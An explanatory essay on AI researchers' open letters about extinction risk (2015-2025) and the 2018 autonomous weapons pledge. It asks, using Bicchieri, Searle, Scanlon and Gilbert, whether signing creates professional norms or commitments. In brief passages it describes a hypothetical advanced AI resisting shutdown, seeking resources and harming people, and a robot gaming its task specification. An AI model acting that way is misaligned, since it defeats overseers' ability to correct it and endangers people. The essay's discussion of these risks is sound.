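# Scientists' Open Letters on AI Extinction Risk as Professional Norms

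## The five statements and what a professional norm is

Between 2015 and 2025, AI researchers signed five widely known public texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. All five are open letters in the broad sense that many people signed them and they address either a named audience or the world in general. They ask for different things, from more research in 2015 to a prohibition in 2025, and only one, a single sentence from May 2023, has the word "extinction" in its main text. They still belong together because one organisation was behind four of them, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, signed the first, the fourth and the fifth.

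### The texts in date order

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, organised the first statement, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on the institute's website on 11 January 2015. The same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. A day later, the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds. The letter names no addressee, but its signatories are in effect recommending a direction of research to their own field.

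In January 2017 the institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together at Asilomar in California, and the meeting produced 23 principles, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). They concern anyone who studies, funds or builds AI, but don't assign tasks to anyone by name. CSER (2017) reported over 1,500 signatures by 31 January.

The institute's third text, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories call on "all AI labs" to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs do not stop. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures.

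Two months later, on 30 May, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement doesn't specify who should act. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter the following week that hundreds of scientists and public figures had signed. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; no leader from Meta signed.

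The Future of Life Institute published the last text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. The statement has no addressee either, though only governments can impose a prohibition. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000.

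| Text | Public by | Date on the organiser's website | Signatures on the organiser's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | 28 October 2015 | 11,251 (6 September 2026) |
| Asilomar principles | 31 January 2017 | 11 August 2017 | 5,720 (5 April 2026) |
| Pause letter | 29 March 2023 | 22 March 2023 | 31,810 (3 August 2026) |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | 30 May 2023 | no total |
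| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 134,015 (6 September 2026) |

Some dates on the Future of Life Institute's website are misleading. The 2015 letter is dated nine months after its release, and the Asilomar principles more than six months after theirs, although the institute's own *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) correctly places the principles in January 2017. The launch announcement for the superintelligence statement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is now dated 27 March 2026, five months after Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch. These dates matter for any claim about influence, because a company policy from the spring of 2017 would seem to predate the Asilomar principles when it actually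 came after them.

A signature total means little without its date and the website it came from. For the superintelligence statement, the institute's main website showed 106,385 signatures in April 2026 and 134,015 in August, while the statement's own site showed 71,390 in late July, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The public can also sign most of these texts, so a large total is mainly evidence of public support. It is evidence of researchers' opinion only after someone has sorted the names.

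### Why some researchers fear extinction

Engineers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from the finished system what it will aim at in situations the training did not cover. While such systems are weaker than people, a wrong aim does limited damage, because somebody notices and switches the system off. The worry is about a system that plans, persuades and does technical work better than people do. Staying switched on and controlling more resources would help it achieve almost any aim, and people might no longer be able to correct it. Even without malice, it could kill people by using what they need to live on, once they had lost the means to stop it. Consistent with this argument, Bengio says in Hardin that he wants scientists to find out how to build systems that cannot harm people, whether through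 misalignment (aims that differ from what the makers intended) or through malicious use.

Competition between developers makes the problem harder. A company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose its market to one that does not, so each has a reason to release a system sooner than it would like, even if it knows about the danger. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". The "extensive research" it cited includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, but also *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is about the harms of existing language models.

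Others reject the case for extinction for different reasons. Some doubt that anyone will build a system so far beyond human ability. Some expect engineers to find and correct faults, as they have with other machines. Others think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, or that it works as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The Los Angeles Times (2023), in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, asked whether the May 2023 statement was a marketing ploy. That is a fair question about the executives who signed, but less so about the many university professors who did, and a warning that is good for business can still be true.

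### What a norm is

In ordinary talk a "norm" may be a law, a custom, a moral rule or just whatever most people do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the word an exact sense in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule of behaviour R, a type of situation S and a population P. The situation has to be one of mixed motives, in which people's interests conflict although they could all gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

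- *Contingency*: each of these people knows that R exists and that it applies in S.
- *Conditional preference*: each prefers to follow R in S, provided that (a) they believe that enough of P follows it, and (b) they believe that enough of P expects them to follow it. Some people need more than (b): they must also believe that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

Bicchieri calls these people conditional followers. The population follows the norm only if enough of them also believe that the provisos hold. A norm can therefore exist in a group where few people obey it, because each is waiting for signs that the others do. No fixed number counts as "enough". Each person has their own threshold and follows the norm when they believe that others have reached it.

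Bicchieri uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how a norm affects a choice. Suppose the heads of two AI companies face her payoffs when each chooses between thorough safety testing and cutting corners. If both test, each gets 3; if both cut corners, each gets 1; if only one cuts corners, that one gets 4 and the other gets 0. Someone who cares only about their own payoff will cut corners whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If both choose this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they could have had.

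Someone who follows a norm of testing ranks the outcomes differently. They most prefer that both test, then that both cut corners, then that only they cut corners, and last that only they test. If both people rank the outcomes this way, each wants to do what the other does. Mutual testing and mutual corner-cutting are both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. So a public statement could change conduct without changing anybody's values, but it would have to change those expectations. Colleagues who see a signature under a warning learn that the signatory is worried. Bicchieri's provisos are about what the signatory does and what the signatory expects colleagues to do, and a person can be very worried without changing either.

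Her definition also separates norms from three things that resemble them. A law is written down and backed by formal penalties, whereas a norm is informal, and the penalty for breaking it ranges from none to gossip to ostracism. A habit does not depend on what other people do. Bicchieri would keep brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped. A personal conviction, at least in principle, does not depend on others either, since someone who thinks killing is wrong does not change their mind on learning that the neighbours kill. The test is what a person would do if they found out that colleagues had stopped complying and no longer expected it of them. A researcher who would still refuse to train a more powerful model is acting on conviction. Even if a thousand researchers each refused for private reasons like this, their refusals would not amount to a norm.

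### How a norm comes about

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the growth of norms between states. The first is *emergence*, in which "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct, try to persuade others, usually from an organisation that gives them information and an audience. If they win over a critical mass, the norm reaches a tipping point, though many norms never do. A *cascade* then begins, in which other states adopt the norm faster and with less persuasion at home, because early adopters put pressure on them and because they want to be legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. The last stage is *internalisation*, when people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Convention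 of 1848, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years.

Finnemore and Sikkink observe that a norm among states rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of them have adopted it, but there is no reason to expect the same fraction for scientists or companies. Their point about critical states, those without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose, applies better. In the campaign against land mines, for example, a country that neither made nor used them was not critical. By the same reasoning, thirty thousand signatures from people who don't train large AI models may do less to establish a norm about training them than the conduct of a few companies that do.

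### What makes a norm professional

A professional norm is a norm in Bicchieri's sense whose population P is an occupation. Members follow the rule partly because they believe that their colleagues follow it and expect them to do the same. Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. For a professional norm, that identity is an occupation, such as doctor, soldier or engineer, and the norm does not bind people outside it.

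Such a norm also rests on special knowledge. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a model has been tested adequately, so they rely on people who can, and those people's standards for good work have great influence. Finnemore and Sikkink report that World Bank economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits, and so could not defend the projects as good economics. Colleagues also pass the norm on and hold each other to it. Doctors learn in training to put life first, and soldiers learn to give it up for certain ends. Enforcement can range from a raised eyebrow to a written code with penalties.

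Given these marks, it matters who signed. At one count the Asilomar principles had 1,200 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 from other people, so about two in three came from outside the field. The Center for AI Safety sorted the names under its 2023 statement into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the first group and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the second. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed the superintelligence statement. Signatures like these may well influence a legislature, but they aren't evidence of what AI researchers expect of one another. A company is not a member of the occupation either, but it employs members and can make it easy or hard for them to follow a norm.

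People can show that a norm exists by avoiding situations where it applies or by justifying a breach, as well as by obeying it. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour in return. They never broke the rule of returning favours, and the trouble they took to avoid owing one shows how strong the rule was. Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. In their example, the United States acknowledged a norm against land mines when it explained why it had to keep them in Korea. An AI company that explains at length why it is going ahead may also be acknowledging a norm against doing so, whereas one that sees nothing to explain probably recognises no norm.

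Two questions follow for the five texts. What did signing oblige people to do? And did researchers and companies then behave differently?

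## What a signature commits a person to

What a signature commits a person to depends first on the kind of sentence they sign. A crowd could sign "We believe the ice is thin", "Please stay off the ice" or "We will stay off the ice", but a signer who then goes skating has broken their word only if they signed the last. The philosopher John Searle worked out a way to tell these kinds of sentence apart.

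### Stating, asking and promising

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorts the things people do with words mainly by their purpose. Three of his five classes matter most for open letters:

- *Assertives* (which he calls "representatives" in this paper) commit the speaker to something's being the case. They express a belief, and it usually makes sense to call them true or false.
- *Directives* are attempts by the speaker to get the hearer to do something. They express a wish, and they range from a mild suggestion to an order.
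- *Commissives* commit the speaker to a future course of action. They express an intention. Promises, vows and pledges are commissives.

Searle explains part of the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. If the detective had written "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he could simply correct his list. The shopper couldn't fix his mistake by changing his list, because his basket was supposed to match it. Assertives are like the detective's list, and both directives and commissives are like the shopper's. A request differs from a promise in whose conduct has to change. If a request isn't granted, the hearer has failed to do something and the speaker may have done nothing wrong, whereas an unkept promise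 is the speaker's failure.

The remaining classes are *expressives*, such as thanks and apologies, and *declarations*, which make something true by declaring it, as when an employer fires someone. A declaration normally requires the speaker to hold the right position in an institution. Signatories hold no such position, however many there are, so they can only ask for a prohibition.

People often do several of these things at once. Searle's example is a protest, which both expresses disapproval and petitions for change. The philosophy news site Daily Nous aptly called the 2023 pause letter a petition in its headline, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

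### The wording of the five texts

The table classifies the central sentence of each text. The Asilomar text has no central sentence, so the table uses principle 5, on avoiding races, which comes closest to a rule of conduct for particular people.

| Text | Main verb | Kind of act | Who must act | Deadline | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter (2015) | "recommend" | mild directive | nobody named; researchers and funders by implication | none | none; no baseline for "expanded research" |
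| Asilomar principle 5 (2017) | "should actively cooperate" | assertive about a duty, also usable as a directive | "teams developing AI systems" | none | none |
| Pause letter (2023) | "call on" | directive | "all AI labs"; governments if a pause cannot come quickly | start at once, last at least six months | a "public and verifiable" pause, but no verifier and no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" |
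| Extinction statement (2023) | "should be" | assertive, with a directive implied | nobody named | none | none |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | "call for" | directive | nobody named; in practice governments | no starting date; ends on two conditions | none; no threshold for either condition |

The two "should" sentences are the hardest to classify. One can sensibly answer "that's true" or "that's false" to the claim that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. This is Searle's simplest test for an assertive, although he adds that it isn't decisive. But few people would sign the sentence without wanting somebody to act on it. Searle finds the same double use in warnings. "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" gives information, "I warn you to stay away from my wife" tells someone what to do, and a warning can also do both.

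None of the five texts contains a plain first-person promise, a "we will" followed by something the signatories themselves will do. In 2015 the signatories "recommend" and "believe", in the pause letter they "call on" and "agree", and in 2025 they "call for". The extinction statement has no first person. Asilomar principle 19 does use "we", but "we should avoid strong assumptions" about how capable AI may become is a recommendation about what to assume.

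Signing the pause letter still commits people to wanting a pause. The Future of Life Institute invites readers to add their names to "demonstrate your support", and on Searle's account anyone who makes a request expresses a wish for it to be granted, even if they don't have that wish. So somebody who signed while hoping that no laboratory would pause was insincere, though they didn't break a promise, because signing wasn't one.

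### When the signatory is one of the people addressed

Many signatories build AI systems, which makes some of the Asilomar principles harder to interpret. Under Principle 9, as the Future of Life Institute publishes it, "designers and builders of advanced AI systems are stakeholders" in the moral implications of how people use and misuse those systems, and have a responsibility to shape those implications. A designer who signs this seems to accept a responsibility of her own.

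A researcher who signs principle 9 of the Asilomar AI Principles accepts that AI developers have a responsibility to shape the moral implications of their systems, but she doesn't promise to do so. Suppose a surgeon signs the sentence "Surgeons should sleep before they operate". If she then operates exhausted, colleagues can quote the sentence to her, and she can't reply that she didn't know the rule or doubts it. But if the rule is right, it applied to her before she signed, and it applies equally to surgeons who refused to sign. A promise to sleep would have given her a duty that they don't have. Signing principle 9 likewise takes away an excuse without adding a duty. The principle is also too vague for anyone to break clearly, since no particular act counts as failing to "shape" the implications of a system.

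Principle 5 is more definite, but it is about teams, and a team needs another team to cooperate with. A junior engineer can't arrange that with a rival company, while the head of a laboratory might. According to Searle, "I promise that Henry will be here on Wednesday" is a real promise only if it means that the speaker will see to it that Henry comes. By the same reasoning, a laboratory head could promise her team's cooperation in a way that the engineer could not. But even she doesn't make that promise just by signing a sentence about what teams should do.

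A call on "all AI labs" raises the same problem for signatories who work in one, since they belong to the group they are asking. Searle could not make a request to oneself count as a promise, although doing so would have let him merge two of his classes of speech act. A promise is meant to bind the speaker, not to get the speaker to act, and a request doesn't necessarily oblige anyone.

### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

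AI researchers have also signed a text that does bind them, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). It opens with an assertive, "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine", followed by a directive calling on governments to create norms and laws against such weapons. Because those are lacking, the signatories pledge that "we will neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. They end by asking companies, leaders and other individuals to join them.

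Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm, although its web page is now dated 6 June. In 2017 more than 100 roboticists and AI researchers had urged the United Nations to keep strict oversight of these weapons (Fortune, 2018), but they were asking the UN to act rather than making a commitment themselves. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), from a US Defense Department information centre, the people involved had never before pledged individually not to develop the technology.

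On the day of the announcement Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90. DSIAC put the organisations at nearly 300. By 15 August 2026 the pledge's page showed 5,218 signatures. The organisations on the Future of Life Institute's list include:

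- Google DeepMind, the research laboratory Element AI and the robot makers Clearpath Robotics and Hanson Robotics;
- University College London, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and the Vector Institute;
- professional associations, among them the European Association for Artificial Intelligence and its Swedish, Italian, Canadian and Brazilian counterparts;
- the XPRIZE Foundation and the Future of Life Institute itself.

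Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI aren't listed as organisations, although many Google employees signed for themselves, including Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research. Two companies appear twice, and "Journal" and "founder" are listed as organisations, which suggests that nobody checked every entry. Checking matters more for a pledge than for a call, because anyone may ask a government for something, but only a person with the right authority can promise on behalf of a university.

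The pledge applies from the moment of signing, so it needs no deadline. Conn describes the weapons as systems that identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision, which gives a rough test of compliance. This description excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. An engineer who signs and then writes targeting software for a weapon that fits the description has broken the pledge. It is harder to say what counts as "support", for example whether it includes publishing a general image-recognition method that may unintentionally help a weapons maker. The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it and doesn't provide for anyone to check compliance.

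Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, signed the 2015 research letter, this pledge and the 2023 extinction statement. They were willing to bind themselves in public when the text included a promise. The organisers of the other two didn't write one, so its absence isn't evidence that the founders refused to make one. Many of the pledge's signatories probably also gave up little by signing, because they had no plans to build such weapons. Some companies promised more than the pledge required. In material that the Future of Life Institute (2018) published with it, the AI company Lucid promised not to allow its technology to be used for any weaponry, autonomous or not.

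### Scanlon on leading others to expect something

If the five texts contain no promises, signatories might still owe something because of what others came to expect of them. A promise is a peculiar source of duty in any case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains, nobody has to make one, and the duty it creates is owed only to the person who received it. David Hume thought it mysterious that a form of words could do this, and compared it to transubstantiation. His own answer was that promises bind because of a social convention. T. M. Scanlon, in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues that the duty needs no convention, because it comes from a more general duty to take care over what we lead other people to expect. His Principle F, for fidelity, runs roughly as follows for two people, A and B:

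1. A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X, unless B agrees to release A.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A is trying to give B that assurance and has good reason to think that it has worked.
4. B knows these things about A.
5. A wants B to know them, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and this intention.
7. So, unless something special justifies not doing it, A must do X or get B's consent.

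None of the premises contains the word "promise", so in principle someone could meet them all by signing a letter. The obligation also doesn't depend on B losing anything. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, describes Scanlon's example of a person with an embarrassing secret who asks you not to tell it. Once you give your word, you owe him your silence, even though he would have acted no differently without it. Scanlon also has weaker principles, which forbid manipulating people and call for protecting them from loss when they rely on a false impression one has given. According to the notes, A can satisfy those principles by warning B in time or compensating B afterwards, and only Principle F obliges A to do the thing itself.

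The first problem with applying this to an open letter is premise 1. A stranger who finds a name among thousands has no reason to expect any particular conduct from that person. Friends and colleagues can go by someone's past behaviour, but the stranger has only the signature, which endorses a request to somebody else. It would be circular to reply that readers expect signatories to act because signing obliges them to, since on Scanlon's view the expectation creates the obligation. The Pomona notes raise this problem for ordinary promises: B expects A to mow the lawn because A is obliged to, and A is obliged to because B expects it. *Scanlon on Promising* contains a broader version of the objection, that every attempt to reduce promise-breaking to disappointed expectations ends in a logical impasse. Scanlon does answer the charge of circularity, and two people who know each other have other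 grounds for trust, but strangers reading a list of names on a web page have hardly any.

The weapons pledge fits this account much better. Its signatories publicly told readers what they would not do, and governments and citizens plausibly wanted that assurance. B's power to release A is still hard to apply, because if the assurance went to the public at large, it isn't clear who could release a signatory.

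### Gilbert on joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert starts from groups instead of pairs. Her favourite cases are small, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment* notes, such as two people walking or painting a room together. If one walker turns off without a word, the other can object "We were going together", which asserts a right and doesn't just express disappointment. Gilbert explains this right by a joint commitment, which people make together to do something "as a body". No single party can end a joint commitment, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 161* puts it, because no single party made it. This distinguishes it from two personal decisions that happen to match, since each person can drop their own decision alone.

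Gilbert thinks that large populations of strangers can commit themselves jointly as well. Lefkowitz, in *A Theory of Political Obligation*, a review of her book of that name, sets out her conditions:

1. The people share a conception of the population they belong to, such as "people living on the island".
2. Each is ready to enter the joint commitment with all the others.
3. Each has expressed this readiness, as a member of that population.
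4. The readiness is common knowledge, so that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone knows, and so on.

If all four hold, the members owe it to one another to do their part, and each has the standing to demand this of the others and to rebuke those who don't. Gilbert also defines social rules in terms of joint commitment, so that a population has a rule when its members are jointly committed to accepting that they are to do A in circumstances C. This is more demanding than Bicchieri's kind of norm, whose followers may stop when they see others have stopped.

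Signatories of an open letter can meet Gilbert's first condition, since they share a conception of themselves as "the people who signed". A public list of names also goes some way towards the common knowledge in the fourth. The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement partly to create common knowledge of how many experts take severe risks seriously, and the Future of Life Institute had a similar aim for the superintelligence statement. But this is common knowledge of an opinion. Gilbert also requires people to show that they are ready to be bound together, and to be aware that they will then owe each other something. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 160* stresses that similar intentions aren't enough for her, even when each person knows of the others' intentions. The thousands of people who typed their names into a web form over several years to support a request did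 not show that they were ready to be bound together. The pause letter does include the words "Let's enjoy a long AI summer", and people often use "let's" to propose doing something together. But the "we" in that passage is society as a whole, which didn't accept the proposal.

Gilbert could reply that people can express readiness through actions as well as words, if the background makes those actions intelligible. If scientists who signed such letters regularly stopped work together, signing might come to mean "I am ready to stop with you", but so far it doesn't. The wording of the weapons pledge expresses readiness without any such background. Its signatories "opt to hold ourselves to a high standard", write "we will", and ask others to "join us in this pledge".

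Lefkowitz questions whether a joint commitment gives anyone a reason to act. In one of Gilbert's cases, Jack surprises Carol while she is robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert thinks Jack then has a real but non-moral obligation to Carol, which other considerations may outweigh. Lefkowitz grants that it would make sense for Carol to rebuke Jack if he called the police, and that the same rebuke would be bizarre from a second burglar to whom he had promised nothing. But he denies that this gives Jack any reason to keep quiet. If Lefkowitz is right, co-signatories could have standing to complain about a colleague who had no duty to act differently.

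### A scientist who signs and goes to work

Suppose Ines trains models at a large AI laboratory. One evening in March 2023 she signs the pause letter, and the next morning she goes back to work on a model that will be more powerful than GPT-4.

On Searle's account, Ines has broken no promise. She has asked laboratories to stop, and she is sincere as long as she wants them to. It would be odd for her to say "I call on all labs to pause, but I don't want them to", but not "I call on all labs to pause, and I'll keep working until mine does", even if a critic might call the second hypocritical. The signatories also asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", which would not happen if Ines alone stayed at home.

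On Scanlon's account, what a signer owes others depends on what she has led them to expect. Strangers who read the list expect nothing definite of her, so she owes them nothing under Principle F. But suppose she tells her colleague Tom, "I've signed, and I won't touch the new model", knowing that he wants that assurance before he refuses the work himself. She then has to keep her word or get his consent to break it, and a warning on the morning she changes her mind may not be enough. This duty comes from the conversation, and she would have it even if she had never signed. If she had instead carelessly let Tom guess from her signature that she would refuse, Scanlon's weaker principles would probably apply, and she could meet them by correcting him before he risked his job.

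On Gilbert's account, the other signatories have no standing as co-signatories to rebuke Ines for going to work, because the group never committed itself as a body to stopping. At most they are jointly committed to the call itself, and could complain if she lobbied against a pause the following week. If Ines and twenty-nine others in her laboratory had met and each had openly agreed to stop together, she could not withdraw alone, and the others could demand an explanation. She may also have reasons to refuse the work that don't depend on any signature, such as its danger.

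Now suppose Ines heads the laboratory. Her signature is still a request, but everyone knows she can grant part of it herself. Her staff and competitors may reasonably take it as a sign of what her company will do, and a rival might delay a training run because of it. If she signed to get rivals to stop, and let them believe her own laboratory would stop too when she had no such intention, she wronged them on Scanlon's account, even though she promised nothing. Even without such a scheme, she has to take care that they don't lose out because of a false impression she gave. If she means to keep training until the others stop, she needs to say so where they will see it.

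## The 2015 letter and the duty to research safety

### The Puerto Rico meeting

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. The rules barred journalists from attending and prohibited anyone from publishing a participant's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The sessions covered jobs, law and the arrival of human-level AI. One, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about whether an AI system might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Elon Musk was among the speakers.

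Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of the letter and an attached research document, according to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Dewey worked. Conn (2015) writes in *2015*, the institute's review of the year, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" there had signed by the end.

The list of prominent signatories begins with Russell, then Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, and then Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The three founders of DeepMind come soon after. Musk and Stephen Hawking also signed before the public release. All eleven members of the conference's scientific organising committee signed, so the early list shows that some very senior people backed the letter,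 but it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary AI researcher thought in 2015.

### What the signatories recommended

According to the signatories, AI research had until then focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". A method for recognising faces, for example, works equally well for finding lost children and tracking dissidents. The signatories wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and explained this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That explanation fits "robust" better than "beneficial". A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator wants is robust, but doing what "we" want benefits people only if "we" includes more than the system's owner.

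The words "as well as" also matter, because they mean nobody has to give anything up. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who helped fund the conference, later compared advanced AI to a rocket, which needs steering once it has picked up speed. The 2015 signatories asked for more research on steering AI, but did not ask anyone to slow its development.

*To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (Brustein, 2023) called the letter's tone "predominantly upbeat". The signatories mention "potential pitfalls" without describing any, but they list an end to disease and poverty among the benefits they imagine. This made it easy for people who disagreed about the danger to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, signed the letter, and so did Yann LeCun of Facebook, who has publicly dismissed such fears. It also means that readers can't tell from a signature which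 risks the signatory had in mind.

### The research document

The document attached to the letter is more specific. It is divided into short-term and long-term priorities, and four technical topics appear in both parts. The table gives one question for each topic.

| Topic | Short-term question | Long-term question |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | In what order will jobs become automated, and what will that do to wages? | no separate heading |
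| Law and ethics | Who is liable when a self-driving car causes a death? | no separate heading |
| Verification | How can engineers prove that a robot meets its specification when they know its surroundings only in part? | How can a system that rewrites itself show that its new version is safe? |
| Validity | How can designers specify a task so that a machine can't satisfy the wording in an unwanted way? | How can a system learn human values from what people do? |
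| Security | How should AI systems in a network decide which others to trust? | Can engineers build a "container" for a system that might behave dangerously? |
| Control | How should a self-driving car hand control back to its driver? | How can designers build a system that doesn't try to avoid being switched off? |

The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in what verification aims to prove, which is that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An engineer can prove this and still build a harmful machine, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The drafters borrow an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it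 up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Engineers can't prove that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

Self-modification makes verification harder. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A machine that relies only on formal proofs therefore has no straightforward way to establish that an equally powerful successor reasons reliably. The drafters left open whether anyone could solve this problem.

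The drafters justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. Most researchers would not confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, and the drafters recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify insuring a home, they argue, a small chance of very powerful AI is enough to justify "a modest investment" in making it safe. This argument supports spending a modest sum, but doesn't settle how much the field should spend. The comparison is also imperfect because safety research may fail, while insurance pays out after a fire.

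One of the short-term questions is what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI. The drafters listed "professional ethics" as a subject for research, so signing the letter didn't mean accepting an existing code of conduct.

### Endorsing an aim and undertaking to pursue it

Endorsing an aim means saying that it is worth pursuing, while undertaking it means committing to do something towards it. When someone endorses more cancer research, anyone's research helps achieve what they want, but someone who has undertaken to do cancer research must do some themselves.

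The 2015 letter endorses an aim when it says "We recommend expanded research". Suppose Omar, a speech recognition specialist, signs it in January 2015 and for the next ten years publishes only on the accuracy of speech recognition. Has he broken a commitment?

There are good reasons to think that signing the letter did not commit Omar to doing safety research. The signatories recommended that the field do more research, which it can do without Omar, just as people who call for more doctors needn't study medicine. They didn't specify how much research or by when. Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed too, and nobody expected them to work on software verification. The drafters also last updated the Future of Life Institute's research document on 23 January, twelve days after the public release, and the first signatories can hardly have promised to carry out a list that was still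 changing.

The case against Omar starts from the letter's words "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". He builds such systems, so he is one of the people whose work has to improve. If every competent signatory leaves the research to the others, none gets done. Omar is like a man who agrees with his flatmates that the shared kitchen needs cleaning but never cleans it. They can fairly complain, even though he never promised to take a turn.

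However, they would have the same complaint if he had said nothing, because it is based on his use of the kitchen. As with the surgeon who signs a rule about sleep, any duty Omar has comes from his work, and signing only takes away an excuse.

The complaint is stronger against signatories who decide what other people work on. A laboratory head who signed the letter, had money to spare and assigned nobody to safety research for ten years would not have broken a promise either. But her conduct would be evidence that she never wanted the research very much, while Omar's is not, because he may have been better at something else.

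Even a real duty to research safety would be easy to meet in name only. In a follow-up on the grants described below, the funder Open Philanthropy reported growing concern about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Omar could call his next speech-recognition paper a contribution to robustness, and it would be hard to show from the letter's wording that he was wrong.

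### The money and the grants

Some signatories did act. On 15 January 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reported Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute for a worldwide research programme. Musk gave the signatures as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This is unusually direct evidence that the signatures had an effect, although they may not have needed to be public. According to Conn, Musk announced the gift at the end of the conference, about a week before the letter's release, after spending several days with many of the signatories.

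The Future of Life Institute then invited grant proposals. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) described the aim as supporting the research that the letter had called for. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and on 1 July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 teams, for up to three years. Musk's share of this round was limited to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives a lower total of $6.5 million.

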